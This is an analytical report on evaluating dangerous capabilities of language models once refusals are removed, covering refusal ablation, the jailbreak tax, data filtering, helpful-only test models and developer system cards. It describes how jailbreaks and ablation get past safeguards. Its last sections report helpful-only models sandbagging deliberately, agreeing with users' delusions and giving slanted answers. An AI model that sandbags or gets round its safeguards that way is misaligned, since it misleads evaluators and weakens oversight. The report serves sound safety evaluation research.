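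Editing can also damage a model without fully removing its refusals. Young edited eight models with the search-based method, and those that still refused most often also tended to have changed most in their responses to harmless prompts (correlation 0.87). Zephyr, for example, refused only 2 of 100 harmful requests after the edit and had changed little, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 42 and had changed far more. For some models, an evaluator may therefore end up with an edited version that is less capable than the original and still refuses many questions.

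### What a stable MMLU score proves

A stable MMLU score does not show that ablation affected only refusal, though researchers often cite it as evidence that ablation did no harm. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) ablated the refusal direction in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. MMLU accuracy stayed within 2.1% of the original in all of them, as it did when they ablated random directions instead. MMLU accuracy barely changes when a model loses any one direction out of several thousand.

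Other measurements in the study did show changes. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the opening of a harmful answer for each model, let the model finish it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. They compared its replies with those it gave about answers it had written entirely by itself. Before ablation, Qwen3-14B claimed its own answers as intended 74 percentage points more often than those with a planted opening. Ablating the refusal direction nearly eliminated this difference, and in four of the models ablating random directions also reduced it. In Gemma-3-12B, the researchers could not find a clean refusal direction and concluded that ablation had also removed much harmless behaviour, yet its MMLU score was as stable as those of the other models.

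*Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering 24 models with 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. The largest fall in MMLU accuracy after ablation was 2.8 percentage points, and all the other changes were 0.6 points or less. This is reassuring about general knowledge, but in several of the models the edit also barely reduced refusals, so it may have been too weak to do much damage. The larger losses that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured in reasoning models are stronger evidence of harm.

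### The jailbreak tax

Someone who cannot change a model's weights may still get past its refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt written for that purpose. Early studies of jailbreaks mostly counted how often models complied. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that most automatic graders gave high scores to answers that complied but were not useful. It tested 37 jailbreaks with a grader that also measured the quality of the answer, and most of the jailbreaks scored well below the figures in the papers that introduced them.

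Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss of quality its name and a definition:

T = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀

A₀ is the accuracy of a model that has not learned to refuse the questions, and A₁ is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers. Excluding the remaining refusals separates lost accuracy from failure to comply. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%.

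The tax is hard to measure on harmful questions, because few people can grade the answers and outsiders usually have no version of the model without refusals to compare against. Nikolić and colleagues therefore instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmless biology or mathematics questions with known answers. They then tried eight ways of getting past the refusals and compared the results with the original models' scores.

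Fine-tuning and prompts containing many examples of answered questions largely preserved accuracy. The methods that reduced accuracy most had another model rewrite the request, which lowered accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. How often a method got an answer did not predict how good the answer would be. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's own safety training and reworded mathematics problems to mention harmful things. Some jailbreaks then got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with harmlessly reworded problems.

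The good result for fine-tuning seems to conflict with the losses that Dombrowski and colleagues measured. One likely reason is that the training data differed. Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned the models on proper answers to questions in the subject being tested, which could have helped maintain accuracy. The 51 harmful examples in the Safety Gap Toolkit gave the models no such practice on trivia questions.

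### Smaller losses in more capable models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the measurement at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks and newer models. They used five multiple-choice science tests, mostly biology, with harmless questions. The table gives the least and most capable models' accuracy without a jailbreak and their average accuracy with one. The most capable model used its maximum reasoning effort.

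| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Virology, text questions | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Planning of cloning experiments | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

The average jailbreak tax fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6. The cloning test accounted for well over half of Opus 4.6's tax, so the jailbroken model performed almost normally on the other four tests. The strongest jailbreak reduced its accuracy by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

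Scores fell less on tests of recall than on tests of reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the tax was 12.0% on WMDP biology, where reasoning before answering improved normal scores by only about one point, and 21.8% on GPQA, where it improved them by about 25 points. This pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only five tests and they also differed in subject and length. It is consistent with the effects of ablation, which also tend to be worse for mathematics than for general knowledge.

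Losses were larger in a preliminary test where a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 used tools to carry out multi-step research tasks. The average tax across nine jailbreaks was 40%, compared with 8–15% for the same model on the question tests. However, Zhu and colleagues had adapted the jailbreaks from ones designed for single questions, and they think a determined user might find versions that do less damage.

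Nikolić and colleagues found no such improvement with size among Llama models of 8 to 405 billion parameters. The difference may lie in how the jailbreaks work. Most of those in the Anthropic study disguised the question, and more capable models were better at deciphering it. When a jailbreak uses a model to rewrite the question, the rewrite may lose information that even a more capable model cannot recover.

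An evaluator who relies on a few jailbreaks may therefore mistake the tax for a lack of knowledge. Results also depend on how the evaluator asks the question. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each combination of model, test and jailbreak, and kept the best result. No single way was best in more than about 20% of cases, so using only one would usually have understated what the models could do.

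### Compliance with familiar requests only

An edited model may answer the requests used to check the edit and still refuse others. Hadetskyi and colleagues observed that ablated models complied less as requests differed more from those used to find the refusal direction. They give no measurements of this trend, but their results for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, are consistent with it. Ablation reduced its refusals from 100% to 7% on their own cybersecurity prompts, but only from 88% to 51% on cybersecurity prompts from public test sets.

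Their edits may have been unusually narrow because they wanted to remove refusals only in cybersecurity. Joad and colleagues removed most refusals with a direction averaged over many categories, while directions from single categories transferred poorly. But an evaluator who checks an edit only on familiar prompts could still conclude that the refusals are gone and mistake those that remain on the hazard test for ignorance. Evaluators can avoid this error by measuring compliance on the test questions.

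The method used to count refusals can also introduce error. In Young's comparison, a search for stock phrases counted 72.2% of 900 answers as compliant, while a trained classifier counted 95.7%. The two methods differed mostly on answers that included a warning but still responded to the request. An evaluator who treated all of these as refusals would have discarded answers that might have been correct.

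If refusals count as errors, incomplete compliance and damage combine:

S = C′ × A₀ × (1 − T)

C′ is the compliance rate after an attempt to remove refusals, and T is the share of accuracy lost to damage. Suppose a model could correctly answer 80% of the questions, complies with 85% of them and loses 15% of its accuracy:

S = 0.85 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.58

The evaluator records 58% for a model capable of 80%. Dividing by C′ and by 1 − T would recover the true figure only if T is the same for hazardous questions as for the harmless ones used to measure it, an assumption Zhu and colleagues also had to make. Damage and residual refusal lower the score, so a low score after removing refusals is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, although lucky guesses and training that teaches the subject can raise the score.

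### Knowledge that was never there

Removing a model's refusals recovers little about a subject the model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues trained such models by filtering the pretraining data. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might be relevant to hazardous biology, about 8.4% of the collection. The strictest version discarded all of them. For the last stage of training, a milder version kept the flagged documents that a small classifier judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

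Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood far more steps, but even the longest attacks on them used only about 0.05% as many tokens as the 550 billion in their original training. The experiment therefore shows that a small amount of further training cannot replace what the filter removed, but not that the models could never learn it.

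The unfiltered comparison model scored only about 50% on the biology part of WMDP, or about a third after correcting for guessing, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a stronger model. Filtering also has to be thorough, since OpenAI partly reduced the biology texts in gpt-oss's training data and this seemed to have little effect.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could still use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if a search tool had retrieved it. A test without documents or tools can therefore accurately measure what such a model remembers but underestimate what it could help a user do.

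The researchers added a second safeguard, circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. It protected against some uses of supplied information that filtering could not prevent. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the relevant documents.

### How quickly a model relearns

A wrong answer looks the same whether a model has lost access to a fact or never learned it. Researchers try to tell the two apart by training the model on the subject and measuring how quickly its performance improves. If the knowledge is still in the weights, a little training may be enough to make it usable again; otherwise the training has to supply it. *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to suppress a subject during pretraining, measures how much fine-tuning a model needs to match one trained on unfiltered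 data.

According to Jain and colleagues (2023), whom O'Brien and colleagues quote, fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. The wrapper makes the abilities seem to have changed, but further training on a relevant task can quickly revive them. Many unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning, which would explain why the knowledge they suppress comes back so easily.

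*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared the two cases, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. One model had learned medicine before the researchers applied a leading unlearning method, while the others had trained on filtered data. When the researchers fine-tuned them on medical text, the unlearned model improved steeply almost at once and the filtered models improved more gradually. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on data with individual medical tokens filtered out needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to catch up with an unfiltered model.

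The contrast was much weaker when the filter had removed whole documents. The filtered model then needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to relearn the material as the unlearned model. An evaluator who has just one model, and does not know how its developer trained it, has no obvious threshold for calling relearning fast or slow.

The result also depends on how well the evaluator carries out the fine-tuning, because a poorly chosen setting can make suppressed knowledge look missing. *DETER* cites evidence that stronger settings can greatly reduce the resistance reported in earlier tests. It therefore tuned the size of the training steps for each attack before measuring how much data the attack needed.

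*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) raises a more fundamental objection, which is that two models can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. A toy model with two weights, q and k, shows why. Suppose its output depends only on their product. The pairs (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) both give 4, so the two versions behave identically. If a training step adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, the product changes by approximately

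η × g × (q² + k²)

where η is the step size and g is the error signal. The sum in brackets is 8 for the first pair and 64.25 for the second. With the same data and settings, the second version therefore starts out learning about eight times as fast, although it contains no additional knowledge.

The paper applied this idea to the models from *Deep Ignorance*. Rescaling some of the unfiltered model's attention weights left its answers unchanged but made it relearn more slowly than the strictly filtered model, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on the biology texts. This result holds for particular runs and a limited amount of training, but it means that missing information may not have been the only reason the filtered models recovered slowly.

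The paper also proves that complete filtering leaves the weights with no information about the particular documents removed, in the sense Deeb and Roger use to define unlearning. However, a model may still be able to work out some answers about the subject from ordinary biology.

Rapid recovery is therefore stronger evidence that a model has hidden knowledge than slow recovery is that it lacks the knowledge. Deeb and Roger's test depends less on speed, because it checks whether facts left out of the retraining come back. If those facts return, the model must have kept them, regardless of how its weights are scaled.

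## Why hazard assessments test helpful-only models

Removing refusals from a finished model can damage the model or leave some refusals in place. The company that built the model controls its training, so it can instead make a version that complies with all requests, known as a helpful-only model, and keep it for research and hazard tests.

### How developers make one

The easiest way to get a helpful-only model is to use a snapshot, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. If a developer trains for helpfulness first and refusal later, a snapshot from between the two stages should comply with most requests, but it lacks whatever the model learned afterwards. If the developer trains for both at once, no such snapshot exists, and Bowen and colleagues note that the developer then has to create a helpful-only model specifically for testing. One way is to train the finished model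 further and reward it for complying, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This keeps the abilities gained late in training but adds a step that the released model never went through.

Anthropic's system cards, the long documents it publishes with each new model, describe its helpful-only models in different ways. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists several helpful-only snapshots from which the company had removed safeguards and other harmlessness training, which includes training to refuse requests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines a helpful-only version as one without any safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions a helpful-only variant "with reduced safety training", which could mean that some of that training remained. If so, the variant might still refuse some requests and score below its true ability.

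Bowen and colleagues propose a stricter standard. A model tested before safeguards are added should comply with every request it can fulfil, and it should do at least as well as the released version on uncontroversial subjects. An evaluator can check the first condition by counting refusals on the hazard test, and the second by comparing the two versions on harmless tests.

A helpful-only model differs from a product with looser safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable, which anyone can use, has additional safeguards that block risky biology and cybersecurity tasks, and Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted organisations. Anthropic at one point describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but the model still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. For the biology tests most affected by refusals, Anthropic used a helpful-only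 snapshot rather than Mythos.

### The case for measuring ability first

Developers set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and choose safeguards according to which thresholds a model has reached.

1. A capability threshold concerns what people could do with the model's help. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce known weapons.
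2. Safeguards can fail. Users may find a jailbreak or remove refusals through a fine-tuning service, someone may steal the weights, or the developer may publish them.
3. When safeguards fail, users gain access to abilities that the released version would not normally show.
4. Refusals lower the released version's score on openly hazardous tasks, so that score can't show how large those abilities are.
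5. The developer therefore has to measure ability on a version that does not refuse.
6. This measurement does not show how well the safeguards work, so the developer has to test those separately.

A developer also needs to know what a model can do before deciding how much protection it needs. Anthropic, for instance, protects models that it treats as having reached CB-1 with measures including classifiers that check conversations as they happen, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights.

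The second step is the most open to dispute. If a developer could prove that its safeguards would never fail, the model's hidden abilities would matter much less. Bowen and colleagues discuss a related objection based on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use in a given setting. A developer might argue either that its model lacks dangerous abilities or that it reliably refuses to use them. On this view, one convincing argument makes further tests unnecessary.

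They reply that tests should also help a developer plan ahead. Refusal training that works poorly on a harmless model may fail on a more capable successor. If a dangerous model refuses well, the developer still has to know how much harm a failure could cause. This argument is stronger for dangerous models than for harmless ones, because testing harmless models only helps later. Testers can only try the attacks they know about, so without a fallback it is hard to establish that a model reliably refuses.

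### Different decisions for open and closed models

Bowen and colleagues distinguish four possible results, with different implications for the two kinds of release.

| Ability without safeguards | Refusals in the released version | Closed service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Reliable | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| Not dangerous | Weak | May be safe, but later models need better safeguards | May be safe, but later models need better safeguards |
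| Dangerous | Reliable | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe |
| Dangerous | Weak | Unsafe until safeguards improve | Unsafe |

The decision to release a model's weights hardly depends on how well the model refuses, because the developer is releasing something close to the helpful-only version. The developer should also consider what capabilities others could add through further training, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

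For a closed service, whether a dangerous model is fit to offer can depend on how well it refuses. The developer can also offer the same model to different customers with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model that is available to everyone with strong safeguards and to approved organisations with looser ones. A single measurement of the model's ability can inform decisions about both versions, but each set of safeguards needs its own test.

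In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) applied this scheme to four models from 2024. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they used the released models' accuracy on the chemistry part of WMDP as a lower bound on ability. They measured compliance on 39 openly dangerous chemistry questions.

| Model | Accuracy on WMDP chemistry | Compliance with dangerous questions |
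|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

If 60% accuracy is the most a developer can accept, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before any release, o1 may be fit for a restricted service, and the other two may be safe even as open weights. If the limit is 80%, all four pass. The researchers chose these limits only to illustrate how the two measurements work together. With 39 questions, a compliance rate of 10–15% represents four to six answers. Whether a model passes also depends on the accuracy limit, which can't be derived from the measurements.

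### Which version Anthropic used for which test

Anthropic's 2026 documents show that the company used helpful-only models for only some of its tests. For Mythos 5.1, it divided the work roughly as follows.

| What the test measured | Version used |
|---|---|
| How much the model helped experts and non-experts with hazardous biology and chemistry | Mostly an earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Performance on automated tests about known biological weapons | For several scores, the earlier helpful-only snapshot |
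| Performance on automated tests relevant to novel biological weapons | Final Mythos 5.1 |
| Ability to run a simulated influence campaign | Helpful-only variant |
| Cybersecurity capabilities | Final Mythos 5.1 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Final Mythos 5.1 |

Anthropic chose the helpful-only snapshot for the first two rows because refusals tended to lower the scores. The tests on novel weapons used technical stand-ins that look like ordinary research, such as predicting how a biological sequence would behave. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed the same pattern.

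Even a few refusals can matter when a score is close to a threshold. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable. If a model scores 0.81 when it always complies, and a refused attempt scores zero, refusing 2% of attempts would be enough to bring it below the threshold:

0.98 × 0.81 ≈ 0.79

The model scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions with images, while experts averaged 0.22, a gap so large that occasional refusals would not have changed the conclusion. A third automated test gave mixed results, and the company plans to drop the test because its scores may not reflect real-world success.

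Testing helpful-only models can reveal a trend that refusals would hide, as it did in Anthropic's simulated influence campaign. In July 2026, Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run such a campaign by itself, while the fully trained version refused. By September, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that the company associates with greater concern. The helpful-only version of Opus 5.5, released later that month, scored between the two. If Anthropic had tested only fully trained versions, it would have had no Opus 5 score to compare with those of later models. But it called the Mythos result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between the most capable models and its targets were simulated people.

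Anthropic is not entirely consistent about which version of Mythos 5.1 it tested. In the summary at the start of the risk chapter, it attributes all the chapter's evaluations to the final snapshot, but in its later description of the biology tests, it attributes several scores to the earlier helpful-only snapshot. The later description is probably accurate, because it is more detailed and gives a reason for the choice. But the written results list every score under the name Mythos 5.1, so it is hard to tell how closely a particular score reflects the released model.

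### From test scores to a decision

Anthropic considers each release candidate's capabilities along with the trend across earlier snapshots, and does not use a formula to combine the results. The evidence includes automated tests, trials that measure how much a model helps people, and assessments by outside experts. Anthropic may skip the most laborious of these for models that do not advance the state of the art.

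The experts' ratings for Mythos 5.1 show why some judgement is unavoidable. Biology experts rated the model's help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Their median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time. Two of the three chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it a 0. No expert gave a 4. The raters were so few and disagreed so much that an average would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

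In another exercise, Anthropic had five biologists with doctorates work in teams with people skilled in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists did slightly better overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists'. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Exercises like this test whether a model can replace scarce expertise, and they do not require anyone to plan something harmful.

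Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, although it finds it hard to be fully confident whether a model passes that threshold. The protections for CB-1 are already in place, so a more exact answer would change little. Anthropic judges that these protections make the risk of catastrophe in this category low but not negligible.

The decision about CB-2, the higher threshold, matters more. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, mainly because of weaknesses that people noticed while working with it. The model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Most of these people were using the helpful-only snapshot, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the weaknesses may be more pronounced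 in that version.

Anthropic reached the same two conclusions for Opus 5.5, and in November it decided that Mythos 5.2, the successor to Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed it. In one planning exercise he quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a threshold set in advance, a reader cannot tell which result should count for more. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

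Testing a helpful-only model can prevent refusals from reducing the evidence of a hazard, but without a stated threshold, it cannot show how much evidence should be enough.

### Testing the safeguards separately

Developers test safeguards by trying to break them on the version that people will use. Bowen and colleagues point out that these tests can only give a lower bound on the harm a user might cause, because nobody can try every possible jailbreak. Tests of a helpful-only model also give a lower bound, since better prompts or tools might reveal more ability, but they do not depend on whether the testers guessed how an attacker would get past the safeguards.

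A model's responses to harmful requests also depend on which safeguards are active. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors, but handled such requests better on the company's own website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the additional safeguards used in the released product, and it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That result reflects the model's own refusal training and is weak evidence of how often the complete product would block the same requests.

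Safeguards can also change after release. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a test of 542 biology prompts written by subject-matter experts and divided into three levels of risk. SecureBio began repeating the test regularly after finding that the same model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Between early October and early November 2026, most results for models from ten developers barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

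That change shows that a test of safeguards can go out of date within weeks, but it concerns harmless prompts, so it does not mean that the model became more willing to help with dangerous ones. A measurement of ability lasts longer if the weights stay the same, although better elicitation can also make it outdated.

### Company reports in early 2025 and later

The table summarises Bowen and colleagues' findings from their early 2025 review of developers' safety reports and from their later summary.

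| Developer and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Results for a "low-refusal" version | None |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Some results, without refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One general statement, version unclear | One general statement, version unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2.5 | None | Basic results |
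| DeepSeek, R1 | None | None |

The missing results for models without safeguards mattered most where users could change the model. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released their models' weights. Google had not released the weights of Gemini 1.5, but it let customers fine-tune two versions and did not restrict the training data. Bowen and colleagues thought this made the model's safeguards trivial to remove, yet Google had published no results for the model without them.

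Some reports also used unclear terms. Anthropic had not specified how often its "low-refusal" models still refused. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but the models in those tests still refused. An evaluator who trusted that label would have mistaken some refusals for a lack of skill.

Anthropic's row is now out of date. The company's 2026 documents name the helpful-only versions, explain why some tests needed them, and report how the fully trained models respond to harmful requests. But most results with and without harmlessness training still come from different tests, so readers can seldom see how much refusals lowered a particular score. The influence-campaign test of Opus 5 was an exception because Anthropic reported results for both versions.

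OpenAI's study of gpt-oss came closer to what Bowen and colleagues had recommended. It reported scores on the same four biology tests for both the released model and one without refusals. OpenAI had already done well in the 2025 review, so its study is weaker evidence of whether the industry as a whole has improved.

A developer may have good reasons not to publish detailed scores, because the scores could show which model is most useful for causing harm. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies should at least disclose whether a model has crossed a defined threshold. They could share their methods and full results confidentially with government institutes, which would publish summaries. This works only if the threshold is clear enough for someone else to apply, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's biology decisions lacked such a threshold.

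### What outside evaluators can check

Bowen and colleagues found in their review that independent evaluators had mostly tested models with safeguards, possibly because companies did not give them access to other versions. Examples included METR's evaluations of several OpenAI and Anthropic models and a study of four anonymised models by the UK's AI Safety Institute. Outside groups could therefore confirm that a model refused, but could not verify the company's claims about what it could do if it stopped refusing.

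At least one company has since improved access. Anthropic now engages outside evaluators to test versions of its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and considers their findings when deciding whether to release a model. However, access to a version without refusals does not by itself make an assessment independent or complete.

METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the model's release. It used five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly, to judge whether the model could dramatically speed up Anthropic's AI research. Refusals are probably a minor problem for such tasks. METR did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

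Governments could require broader access. Bowen and colleagues recommend giving safety agencies models without safeguards, under strict security and confidentiality rules. They point to Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the authorities evaluate general-purpose models through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code where necessary.

The second draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice went further on reporting. It called for developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, and to test its capabilities separately from its tendencies, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. Both requirements closely match the argument for testing a helpful-only model, but Bowen and colleagues warned that later versions might drop them. SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent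 critical harms, but it did not specify which tests that involved.

### Whether worst-case results overstate the risk

A helpful-only model's score describes what people could do if all the safeguards failed. Most users of a closed service will never be in that position, so the score can greatly overstate the risk when classifiers and monitoring work. A simple model shows how large the difference might be. Let A be the chance that the model could help with a dangerous request if it complied, b the share of such requests that get past working safeguards, and q the chance that the safeguards fail completely, for example because someone steals the weights. The chance that a dangerous request gets useful help is then

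A × [q + (1 − q) × b]

Suppose that A is 0.8, b is 0.01 and q is 0.05:

0.8 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01] ≈ 0.048

The helpful-only score of 0.8 is about 17 times this result, so using it as the expected risk would be a serious overestimate. Testing only the working safeguards would give 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008, which is a sixth of the result, because most of the risk in this example comes from the unlikely case of complete failure. The numbers are invented, and real failures are more complicated. They also depend on the model's capability, since a more capable model is a more attractive target for theft. Still, the example shows why a developer needs to know A even if it trusts its safeguards, and why A alone is not an estimate of the risk.

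Critics also argue that capability tests may understate a model's abilities by missing those that better prompting or tools would bring out. Bowen and colleagues accept this and advise policymakers to treat results as lower bounds and leave a safety margin. A helpful-only score can therefore overstate everyday risk while still understating what a determined attacker could achieve.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with, because a model that hides its abilities might keep doing so after its refusals are gone. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is mainly about misuse by people and that such models need other kinds of tests. Anthropic has looked for signs of this problem in Claude Opus 4.6. According to a company passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, another Claude model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the hazard tests, including some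 from a helpful-only snapshot, for refusals, deliberate errors and low effort.

### The risk of keeping a model that never refuses

A helpful-only model is a hazard because it doesn't refuse requests from anyone who gains access to it. Bowen and colleagues note that the danger may be greater if a company creates it outside its usual training process, where security may be weaker. But they argue that companies can limit access to the model and protect it well.

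How much danger a helpful-only model adds depends on the kind of access someone has. Someone who steals the weights of the released version can probably remove its refusals easily, so a helpful-only copy would save them little work. The added danger is greater with someone who can query a model but cannot copy or modify it, such as an employee or outside tester with limited access, because refusals and classifiers may be their main obstacle. A company therefore has most to gain from controlling who can query the helpful-only version, logging their queries, and deleting copies it no longer needs.

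### Testing a model that nobody will use

The public never receives the helpful-only version, so its score is relevant only if it and the released model have similar abilities. An early snapshot may lack skills the model gained later, so testing it could make the final model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic describes the earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1 as representative and ran other tests on the final version. Testing several snapshots can also show whether abilities were still increasing late in training.

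A more direct check is to give both versions the same harmless tests, which neither refuses. If they score about the same, the helpful-only model is a reasonable substitute, at least for the skills those tests cover. OpenAI made this comparison for gpt-oss with a test of graduate-level science, and removing refusals left the score about the same. If the helpful-only version does worse, its hazard scores are probably too low as well. Similar scores on harmless questions are weaker evidence about hazardous ones, because the two versions received different training on hazardous subjects.

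## Faults of helpful-only models as test subjects

Training a model to comply with every request can change its behaviour in other ways. Some of these changes lower its hazard scores, which defeats the purpose of using a helpful-only model. In 2026, researchers from MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, two fellowship programmes for AI safety research, examined the problem in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*.

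### Five models and their faults

The researchers tested helpful-only versions of three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5). They also tested Jinx-32B, a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and an ablated version of the newer Qwen3.5-35B. There is no public account of how most of these models were trained, so the results show which faults occur but often not why.

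| Fault | Test | Models | Likely effect on a hazard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual refusals | StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests | Sonnet 4.5 and, less so, Opus 4.5 | Too low |
| Deliberate underperformance | Simple arithmetic, with a reason to do badly | Opus 4.5, more than its safety-trained version | Too low, with no visible refusal |
| Agreement with delusions | Conversations with a user who expresses them | Jinx, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5, ablated Qwen | Could go either way |
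| Broader misalignment | Eight open questions, among other tests | Jinx, Sonnet 4, ablated Qwen | Could go either way |
| Regret after complying | Follow-up questions about a harmful answer | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 | Possibly too low in long conversations |
| Slanted political answers | Questions the Chinese authorities consider sensitive | Jinx, ablated Qwen | Wrong answers that count as compliance |

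The last column is an inference, because the study measured the faults and not their effect on hazard tests.

### Refusals that remain

Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful requests in StrongREJECT and several other tests. These refusals hide knowledge just as a released model's do, but they may be easier to overlook because an assessor who believes the model complies with everything has little reason to count them.

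A snapshot from before refusal training can also refuse harmful requests. When the researchers trained open base models only on harmless mathematics dialogues, the models learned to follow instructions on other subjects, but some of them often refused harmful requests. They may have learned this from refusals in their pretraining data. A developer who uses an early snapshot still has to check that it complies.

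Compliance can also vary by subject. Qwen models normally avoid questions that the Chinese authorities consider sensitive, and Jinx still refused some of them. The ablated Qwen model no longer refused, but both models often gave answers that strongly favoured the government, especially in Chinese. Judged only by its refusal count, the ablated model would be a complete success. Removing a refusal can evidently uncover a misleading answer, which an assessor will notice only by grading the answer itself.

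### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. To test for this, the researchers gave models simple arithmetic problems along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in their system prompt. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the safety-trained version. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as often as their safety-trained versions, or less often.

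This doesn't show that helpful-only Opus 4.5 would sandbag on an ordinary hazard test, which gives a model no such goal. The helpful-only version's reasoning explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy, which may be an extreme form of following instructions. The safety-trained version often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, so its low rate may partly reflect that recognition. The result matters most for long tasks in which a model reads files and instructions that could give it a reason to do badly.

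*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that training a model only against explicit refusals might teach it to underperform covertly. If a developer rewards the model only for not refusing, a deliberately weak answer gets the same reward as a good one. Rewarding correct answers would remove that incentive, but on hazardous subjects this requires graders who know the right answers.

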